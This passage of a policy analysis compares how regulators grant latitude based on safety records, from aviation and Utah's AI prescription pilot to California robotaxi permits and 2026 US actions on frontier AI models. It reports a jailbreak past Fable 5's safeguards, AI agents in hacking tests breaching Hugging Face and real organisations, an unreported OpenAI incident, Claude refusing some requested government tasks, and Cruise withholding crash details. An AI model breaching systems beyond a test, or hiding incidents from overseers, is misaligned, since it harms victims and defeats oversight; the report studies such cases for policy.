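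Pre-certification would also have rewarded companies for more than their safety records. A company can have excellent procedures before it has sold anything, and critics in the US Senate questioned whether the FDA could measure qualities such as a culture of safety. Assessing these qualities in advance would have weakened companies' incentive to build a good record later, as advance audits do in Holmström's model.

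Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA gave Boeing a different kind of latitude by letting the company's own employees do much of the certification work, as US law allows. It did so partly because of Boeing's experience and technical expertise, but also because the FAA was short of engineers. Unlike ETOPS, which sets requirements for engine shutdowns and flying time, no rule required a particular accident rate before the FAA delegated each additional task.

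The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and investigators later found that key FAA officials had not fully understood the change. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Despite Boeing's long experience, its own judgement was not a safe substitute for an outside check, particularly when the company was under commercial pressure to avoid extra pilot training.

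The FAA later took back the job of certifying each new MAX as fit to fly. In September 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This delegation is more cautious because the FAA still inspects some of the planes itself and can compare them with those Boeing approves. Boeing's partial return to certifying planes took more than six years, which gives some idea of how slowly a company may regain latitude after a disaster.

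### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot for prescription renewals is the AI rule that most resembles ETOPS. In January 2026 the state announced that it would let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew certain prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. Doctors reportedly check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can issue renewals in that class without a doctor's approval.

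Such a rule rewards the record of one product. Its strength, shared with ETOPS, is that the record comes from the same task for which the company wants more freedom. Treating each class of medicine separately also helps, since good results with blood-pressure tablets may be weak evidence of how the product will perform with antidepressants. The rule resembles the staged permits for robotaxis, though a software company can finish 250 cases very quickly.

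How much 250 cases reveal depends on the error rate the state would accept. A system that made a dangerous mistake in 2% of renewals would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through 250 without one. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance would be 61%, and 100,000 unsupervised renewals would contain about 200 dangerous mistakes. For that lower rate, a record as informative as the one ETOPS requires for 180 minutes would need about 2,500 cases, in which about five mistakes would be expected. These figures assume that the doctors notice every error.

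The rule for what happens when the company fails matters as much as the number of cases reviewed. The company has to earn its latitude only if doctors' objections can delay or prevent the move to unsupervised renewals. If review ends after 250 cases whatever the doctors find, completing those cases is enough. A good design would also keep checking a random sample afterwards, as the FAA keeps counting engine shutdowns after it approves an aircraft.

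### Sandboxes

Utah's pilot is a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends some rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Texas created one for AI in a law that took effect in January 2026. It allows tests of up to 36 months and requires participants to report regularly on how their systems perform. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total.

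To enter these sandboxes, a company mainly has to describe its product, the expected benefits, the risks and what it promises to do about them. A newcomer can therefore get the same waiver as an established developer, which helps companies that would otherwise have no way to build a record. But companies receive this latitude before they have shown that they can use it safely.

A record can matter later, when the company asks for a renewal or wants the government to change the rule permanently. Officials could then compare evidence about the product with the company's original promise. Companies will have a strong incentive to be careful only if they expect officials to refuse renewals after poor results. If a sandbox renews almost every waiver, the record has little effect.

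### Models similar to earlier ones

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety asks developers to have qualified outsiders evaluate the most capable models for severe risks. A developer can skip this evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the full assessment.

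To use the exemption, the developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and the developer must not foresee new ways it could cause serious harm. The exemption rewards developers for assessing an earlier product, and it applies separately to each type of risk.

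The exemption gives a developer lighter duties for staying close to what it has already done. It doesn't help a developer with an excellent history release a much more capable model, because that model doesn't resemble the earlier ones closely enough to qualify. Under ETOPS, by contrast, a fleet with few engine shutdowns may fly farther from an airport than before. The drafters of the EU Code had good reason to be more cautious, because nobody can yet calculate how risk grows with a new generation of AI models the way engineers can for an aircraft flying an hour farther from an airport.

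A developer also has some influence over whether it gets the exemption, because it helps choose the tests and judges how similar the models are. The lighter duty therefore depends partly on the developer's own claims, much as the FAA came to depend on Boeing's account of the 737 MAX.

### Certification under SB 813

California's SB 813, signed in 2026, originally offered AI developers a different reward, a defence against lawsuits. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify developers' products. A developer could have used the defence if its product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property.

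That first version offered a milder sanction to certified developers. To become and stay certified, a developer would have had to meet a private body's standards, subject to outside checks. It would not have needed several years of safe operation, so a new company could have had the same protection as one with a long, clean history.

How well such a certificate rewards safety depends on the certifiers. If developers can choose among them, a lenient certifier may attract more business than a strict one. A certifier could reduce this problem by making renewal depend on measured incidents, and the state could withdraw the licences of certifiers whose clients caused unusually many incidents. A developer would then receive the certificate in return for a promise, but could keep it only with a good record.

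## Robotaxi permits in the United States

Robotaxis have given regulators unusually long experience in deciding whether a company may deploy an AI system more widely. Between June 2022 and August 2026, California ruled on six requests from Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides or to offer them in more places, and approved them all. The state has no equivalent of the ETOPS limit on engine shutdowns, so any evidence that safety records influenced these decisions has to come from the decisions themselves and from what happened after accidents.

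### Two state permits and a federal exemption

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may use public roads. The company describes the conditions its cars can handle, such as places, speeds and weather, and the DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and a company needs its approval before deploying in a new area.

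The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers for money. To charge for driverless rides, the company must hold the DMV's deployment permit, have had a representative car on California roads for at least 30 days, and submit a passenger safety plan. The plan covers matters such as pick-ups, hostile people, complaints and passengers with disabilities. Commissioners vote on a company's first request. Staff can decide later requests if they only need to check, "as a technical matter", that the commission has already authorised what the company is asking for. Anyone may protest a request, but they may not use the protest to challenge policies that the commission has settled.

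The federal government doesn't license automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls. A robotaxi recall often means a software update, and the service may keep running during it.

Some federal standards assume a human driver, so a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals can't meet them. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 such vehicles per manufacturer each year. One way to qualify is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and the exemption must also be in the public interest. These requirements mainly concern the vehicle, and the law sets no minimum safety record for the company.

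### Waymo's four requests

In October 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel. By December 2022, Waymo could offer free driverless rides in San Francisco and charge for rides with a safety driver present. It then asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge for driverless rides.

| Decision | Days since filing | What Waymo gained | Stated basis |
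|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2023 | 241 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco | Complete application; complete and reasonable safety plan |
| 1 March 2024 | 42 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Complete and reasonable safety plan |
| 19 May 2025 | 54 | San José and more of the Peninsula | Complete and reasonable safety plan |
| 14 August 2026 | 198 | A total of 18 counties, and a new vehicle | Complete safety plan |

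Only the first of these decisions, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), assesses Waymo's crashes. It says that Waymo "has maintained a good safety record" because, according to reports to NHTSA, no driverless Waymo in California had been in a collision that injured anyone. But it also says that the rules do not make approval depend on "particular thresholds for past performance".

San Francisco's transport agencies had submitted an analysis suggesting that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of injury collisions than human drivers. The commission rejected it, partly because it covered only six months and an estimated 1.9 million miles. The analysis seemed to rest on two collisions, both involving a Waymo car with a safety driver. In one, another car hit the Waymo from behind. In the other, by Waymo's account, its car didn't make contact with anything.

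The commission was right that this was too little evidence. If collisions happen at random, two in 1.9 million miles are compatible with a true rate of about 0.13 to 3.8 per million miles. But the shortage of data also weakened the commission's finding that the record was good. In a CPUC press release about the vote, Commissioner John Reynolds said the data to judge the cars against human drivers did not yet exist. Similarly, fewer of the city's complaints about blocked streets involved Waymo than other companies, but the city couldn't tell whether Waymo drove better or just drove less.

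San Francisco challenged the permit in court and lost in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment* explains that the judges accepted the finding of a good record because the incidents were few and fairly minor. But they would have overturned the commission's decision only if "no reasonable person" could have reached its conclusions. The ruling therefore shows that the finding was defensible, but not whether the record affected the decision to grant the permit.

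Later decisions contain even less about the safety record. Before the 2024 approval, agencies in Los Angeles and San Francisco asked for more data and more local control, and the San Francisco agencies also wanted Waymo to expand in small steps. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) treated these objections as outside the staff's authority and left road safety to the DMV. That letter and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) both praise Waymo's attention to "continuous evaluation and improvement" and find its plan reasonable and complete. The 2026 letter omits the praise and finds only that the plan is complete.

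By then Waymo had a much stronger record to cite. It claimed 94% fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, although that figure depends on the human benchmark used. The commission cited no crash data in its decision, and it referred to Waymo's record less in its written reasons as that record grew.

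### The delay in 2026

Staff suspended the 2026 request until 27 June and then until 25 September, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). A suspension gives staff more time and doesn't affect a company's existing service. The CPUC's list of requests describes such suspensions as common.

On 1 May, staff asked Waymo how it stopped children from riding alone and how it protected riders during major disruptions. The second question probably stemmed largely from the San Francisco power failures of December 2025, when Waymo cars blocked streets. San Diego's transit agency had cited the episode in its protest, and a judge at the commission had asked about it in January, according to a filing by Waymo (2026). Waymo answered the staff on 15 May, and nobody filed a new protest by the 28 May deadline. The letter doesn't explain why approval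 took another 11 weeks.

R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece, calls the approval fairly rapid by Californian standards. But staff took 198 days to decide, compared with 42 and then 54 days for the two earlier requests. Carpenter's theory predicts that a regulator will decide faster as it gets to know a company. These times are only weak evidence against the theory, because the last request covered far more territory and a new vehicle.

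### Recalls, investigations and pauses

Waymo's cars caused enough trouble between 2023 and 2026 to show whether incidents cost the company any permissions.

| Events | Response | What California did next |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023 | Recall in February 2024 | Suspended the second request for up to 120 days, but approved it on 1 March |
| Cars hit gates, chains and other stationary objects | Federal investigation from May 2024 to July 2025; two recalls | Approved service in San José during the investigation, days after news of the second recall |
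| Cars passed stopped school buses in 2025 | Federal investigation in October; recall in December | DMV approved driving in the 18 counties in November |
| Cars blocked San Francisco streets during power failures in December 2025 | Questions from the commission | Asked for more detail, then approved the 18 counties |
| A car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 | Federal investigations | Approved the 18 counties without mentioning the crash |
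| Cars misbehaved in freeway construction zones in 2026 | Waymo suspended freeway service and issued a recall | Approved the 18 counties soon after freeway service resumed |

Waymo did not lose any permission from California over these incidents, and their clearest effect on a request was the extra question about disruptions. Even the 2024 suspension may have been routine. Newsio (2024) reported that the commission wanted more time for review, and the staff used only about two weeks of that time.

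The freeway case is different because Waymo voluntarily gave up some of its latitude. According to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), the company acknowledged a technical problem but didn't say exactly what had gone wrong. Staff may have waited for Waymo to fix the problem before approving the wider service, which would also explain some of the 11 weeks, but the letter doesn't mention this. If regulators do wait for such problems to be fixed, a company that pauses early may lose a few weeks of business but avoid a formal suspension.

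Some incidents attracted wide attention but had no visible effect on permits. A Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in 2025, and the Los Angeles Times still mentioned it in its report on the 2026 approval.

### Cruise's expansion in August 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in California. The California Public Utilities Commission granted permission in June 2022 in *Resolution TL-19137*, acknowledging that the safety risks were hard to quantify because there had been so little service. Cruise could operate only in parts of San Francisco and only late in the evening. In December 2022, it asked to operate throughout the city at all hours.

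Staff could have decided Cruise's request themselves, but they thought it raised policy concerns and sent it to the commissioners. The commissioners approved it by three votes to one on the same day they approved Waymo's first request. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* contains the same sentence about a good safety record, with Cruise's name in place of Waymo's. Cruise had reported five collisions since June 2022, none of which injured anyone.

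The city's transport agency, SFMTA, said this finding "lacks foundation". By 7 August 2023 the commission had evidence of more than 50 cases in which driverless cars had impeded emergency crews, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2023). Some cars had driven over fire hoses. The resolution called such events hazardous and said near misses may be early signs of serious incidents, but it set no limit on Cruise's hours, territory or fleet.

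The commission therefore treated a good record mostly as an absence of injuries. Including near misses would have made the record look worse, though it's hard to say whether that would have predicted the crash that followed.

The day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach neighbourhood, as Mission Local's *Cruise autonomous vehicles malfunction and clog up North Beach* reported. Later that month, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, according to InsideEVs. This is some of the best evidence that the DMV adjusts a company's latitude based on how its cars perform.

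### The October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, but still allowed tests with a safety driver.

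Cruise also lost its permission to charge for driverless rides, because the commission's rules require a valid DMV permit. In November the commission put Cruise's August expansion on hold but left Waymo's in force. In January 2024 the DMV approved Waymo's move into Los Angeles.

Waymo and Cruise had received the same praise under the same rules on the same day, so they make a fairly good comparison. It suggests that a company can lose latitude because of its own conduct while a competitor keeps its own. In Tirole's model, careful companies suffer when outsiders can't tell them from careless ones, but California's regulators evidently could tell Waymo from Cruise. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo got anything extra for being careful.

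### How much of the sanction was for concealment

The fines on Cruise were for how it reported the crash to regulators. The commission fined it $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise had phoned a commission analyst the day after the crash without mentioning the dragging, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for giving the agency a false report. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist (2024).

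The suspension was far more costly, and the California DMV gave two reasons for it. Times of San Diego quotes the department as saying that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In its order on the testing permit, the DMV puts more emphasis on concealment, saying that Cruise's omission made the cars harder to evaluate and put the public at risk.

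The timing of the suspension doesn't show whether it was mainly for concealment or for the danger the car posed. On 3 October the DMV knew about the crash and let Cruise keep operating, then suspended it 11 days after seeing the full video. The part of the video that had been missing showed the car's worst behaviour, so officials learned at about the same time that the car was more dangerous than they had thought and that Cruise hadn't told them.

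Cruise would probably have faced some restriction after its car dragged a pedestrian even if it had disclosed everything, since the DMV had already sought a smaller fleet after a collision with a fire truck. Concealment may well have turned a partial restriction into a full suspension. It is unclear from the orders whether either reason alone would have been enough.

Cruise may not have meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had trouble with their internet connection. The employees relied on the video and didn't mention the dragging aloud. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. The effect on regulators was much the same as deliberate concealment, because they still didn't learn the most important fact from the company.

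Much of a company's safety record comes from its own reports, so trust in the record depends partly on the company's candour. Cruise itself had reported the five harmless collisions that encouraged the commission in August. Once regulators catch a company leaving out something serious, they have reason to doubt its earlier clean reports.

A company's incentives depend on which penalty it expects. A fine of $7,500 a day is no deterrent to a company backed by GM, which spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The threat of losing a permit is a strong deterrent, but only if the company thinks regulators are likely to find out about a violation. The DMV learned that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian only because another agency told it.

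The DMV said Cruise's suspension had "no set time". Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in 2024 it resumed some testing with safety drivers. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise never resumed its driverless service in California, so we don't know what record would have persuaded the state to let it return.

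### Zoox and Tesla

Amazon's Zoox makes a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. In August 2025 NHTSA exempted it from federal standards for demonstration rides and closed an investigation into whether Zoox had been entitled to certify that the vehicle met those standards. By then Zoox had recalled its software after a crash in Las Vegas. In 2026 NHTSA granted an exemption for commercial use, and paid rides began in Las Vegas that August, according to the Los Angeles Times.

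Zoox received a federal exemption despite having much less experience of driverless service than Waymo, whose Jaguars had never needed one because they have ordinary controls. A company can therefore get an important permission without a record anything like Waymo's, though NHTSA may still have considered Zoox's performance. The exemption leaves state law in place, so Zoox still needs the commission's permission to charge for driverless rides in California.

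Tesla's case shows how much a company's permit status depends on whether it applies. As of February 2026, the commission's list contained requests to charge for driverless rides only from Cruise and Waymo. Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco area has used human drivers, and a newsletter, Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), complained that news coverage was blurring the difference between such rides and driverless ones. In June 2025, Tesla began charging for rides in Texas, which didn't then require a state permit, with an employee in the passenger seat.

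Waymo has wide permission to operate in California and Tesla has none, but Tesla has not applied, so the commission has not refused it anything. Tesla may have expected a refusal, or it may not have wanted to meet the state's reporting requirements. We can therefore learn very little from this difference about how the commission would treat Tesla's safety record.

### Whether the record earned Waymo's expansion

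One reading is that Waymo earned its 18 counties through its safety record. The commission called that record good in 2023, and a court found enough evidence for that view. Cruise lost its permits after it had a serious crash and wasn't open about it, while Waymo continued to grow. The DMV must be satisfied about the risk before it approves a larger area, and it can suspend a permit because of how the cars perform. With Cruise's history, Waymo probably would not have received the DMV's November 2025 approval, which it needed to make its 2026 request.

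The other reading is that the rules would have allowed the expansion even without Waymo's safety record. The commission approved all six requests, including one from Cruise less than eight weeks before its crash. It had no performance threshold, and its staff treated objections about road safety as outside their authority. Waymo got permission to charge fares throughout San Francisco, with no limit on its fleet, when its record was still limited. Recalls and open investigations didn't prevent later approvals. A company with a record half as good as Waymo's might have got the same permits if it had avoided a disaster and submitted a complete plan.

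The second reading fits the documents on the commission's decisions much better. The first might still be right about the DMV, since the commission's letters give the dates of the DMV's approvals but not its reasons. Outsiders have had trouble finding out what the DMV knows. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that after someone requested Waymo's crash data in 2021, the DMV invited the company to seek a court order blocking the release of full crash reports. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) still found that the state's rules lacked sufficient transparency and performance standards.

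On both readings, a company can lose its permits after a serious failure, and Cruise's case is strong evidence for this. As with pollution enforcement, there is better evidence that regulators punish a bad record than that they reward a good one. A merely adequate record might be enough to keep a permit. If so, the prospect of more latitude gives a company little reason to improve further.

There are also too few companies to separate the effect of Waymo's safety record from the effects of its other advantages. Waymo has more experience than its American rivals and a rich parent company, and it tends to expand cautiously. Its 2024 request had the support of 81 organisations and individuals. Any of these advantages could have helped it get permission, and several could also have improved its record. Waymo's caution also makes it hard to tell how much it gained from the 2026 permission, which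 covered much more territory than it planned to serve immediately. The company said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego.

An application from Zoox to charge for rides in California would be a useful test. If both agencies gave Zoox the same freedom as Waymo after a similar wait, despite far fewer miles, that would favour the second reading. If the DMV limited Zoox to a small area and said it needed a longer record, that would be the first clear case in this series of a regulator making wider permission depend on past safety.

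## Government decisions on frontier models in 2026

Frontier developers in the United States needed no permit to release a model in 2026, whereas robotaxi companies in California apply for permits under written rules. When the federal government wanted to stop a model, it therefore had to use powers that Congress had created for other purposes. An executive order on 2 June directed agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). Most of the decisions in the table were made before that process was ready.

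| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it wanted to deploy | Its record then | What the government did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Anthropic | Claude for military use, with two uses excluded | First frontier developer on classified networks | Pentagon excluded it as a supply-chain risk | Claude might not perform when needed |
| 12 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for selected partners | Nearly two years of testing with the government; a dispute over who could use Mythos | Required a licence for foreign users | National security |
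| 26 June | Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Two weeks of talks about a reported flaw in Fable 5 | Exempted approved organisations | Progress in the talks; adequate safeguards |
| By 26 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | A May incident involving RubyGems, which it did not report | Asked it to start with approved partners | Advanced capabilities |
| 30 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A new safeguard against the reported flaw | Lifted the licence requirement | Joint analysis; Anthropic's commitments |
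| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, with restricted cyber features | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Issued no publicly known order | None |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

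Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

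On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy was also worried about the cyber abilities of other laboratories' models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could use either model. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

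### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two grounds for the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

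It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software did not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers and never its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy the model by training its own on those answers, but its rules don't usually treat the mere possibility of extraction as an export. Members of Congress asked questions in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), and a customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

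Both grounds concern what a technology can do and who might obtain it, and neither mentions the developer's safety record. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. Still, officials could choose whether to send the letter, and a developer's record could have affected that choice.

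### Anthropic's objection to the standard

Anthropic obeyed the order and agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the standard the government had applied. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that safeguards across the industry have similar gaps, so recalling a model over one of them would stop almost all new releases if the rule applied to everyone. Anthropic wanted Congress to create a process "grounded in technical facts".

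The company later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response to it was disproportionate.

If Anthropic is right about the rest of the industry, the jailbreak was very weak evidence about the company's safety. In the earlier numerical example, an incident reduced the odds that a developer was careful by a factor of ten. But if almost all developers, both careful and careless, have narrow jailbreaks, finding one barely changes those odds.

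The government's caution is easier to defend as a judgement about the product. The model had unusually dangerous abilities, and officials had less than two days to decide whether a small gap in its safeguards might lead to a larger one. A short pause could have been reasonable even for a developer with an excellent record. Those concerns would not necessarily justify an order that also cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff.

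### The return of the models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a second letter on 26 June that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic said the organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

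Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought well of the old safeguards, the new classifier was probably not the only reason Commerce lifted the controls.

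Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help the government and other developers to agree on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

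In Lutnick's account of the bargain, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity. The company was already doing some of this work. The rest is a promise about future conduct, so the government granted latitude in advance, much as in a regulatory sandbox.

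The company, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has also proposed a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, though the two sides could still have disagreed about the scores.

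### The request to OpenAI

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners because of its advanced capabilities, according to Gold's CNN article *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI agreed, and announced on 26 June that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It called the limited release a short-term step towards a broader one within weeks, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

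OpenAI got much the same terms for GPT-5.6 as Anthropic got for Mythos 5 on the same day. Nobody had publicly accused OpenAI of ignoring a jailbreak, so the model's capability alone may have been enough to bring a restriction. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that anything as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, and that other companies' existing models were not that capable.

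OpenAI was still treated more gently than Anthropic, receiving a request before launch rather than an order afterward. The reason could be better relations with the White House, a greater willingness to cooperate, or timing, since by late June every developer had seen what Commerce could do. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Both companies wanted a codified review instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

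A better safety record is less likely to explain OpenAI's treatment. If officials didn't know about the unreported RubyGems incident, they couldn't have counted it against the company.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March under two laws. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

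The Pentagon's case rested on Claude's restrictions, not on any harm that Claude had caused. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing some of the tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The department worried that a defence system that relied on Claude might fail at a critical moment. A customer that needs a product to carry out its requests can thus see caution as unreliability. A developer may well lose business or permission because of a safeguard if the officials in charge care more about something else.

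The courts have split over the designation. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the part that relied on a law about sabotage by adversaries. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other part, which relied on a second law, by two votes to one. The majority read that law as covering suppliers that can alter how a product works, even with good intentions, and held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not its opinions. The dissenting judge objected that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

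Anthropic is still excluded from defence work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending two days later, when Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

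### What the incidents of 2026 cost developers

The breaches revealed from July onwards were far more serious than anything in Amazon's report. In mid-July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches.

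No government is known to have withdrawn a permission from any of these companies as a result, though there was little to withdraw because the models needed no permit. The government had earlier taken Mythos 5 offline over a jailbreak with no known victims, and Lutnick had explicitly kept the power to tighten the controls on it. The government left Mythos 5 in use after Anthropic admitted that it had broken into other people's systems, and there is no public sign that Lutnick used his power to tighten the controls.

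One explanation is that the breaches happened during tests, so the obvious remedy was to fix the tests rather than withdraw the product. Officials also had a working arrangement with Anthropic by then and had seen how disruptive a sudden withdrawal could be. The breaches dated back to April, so at least some of Anthropic's conduct before the June order was worse than officials' public accounts of that order suggest.

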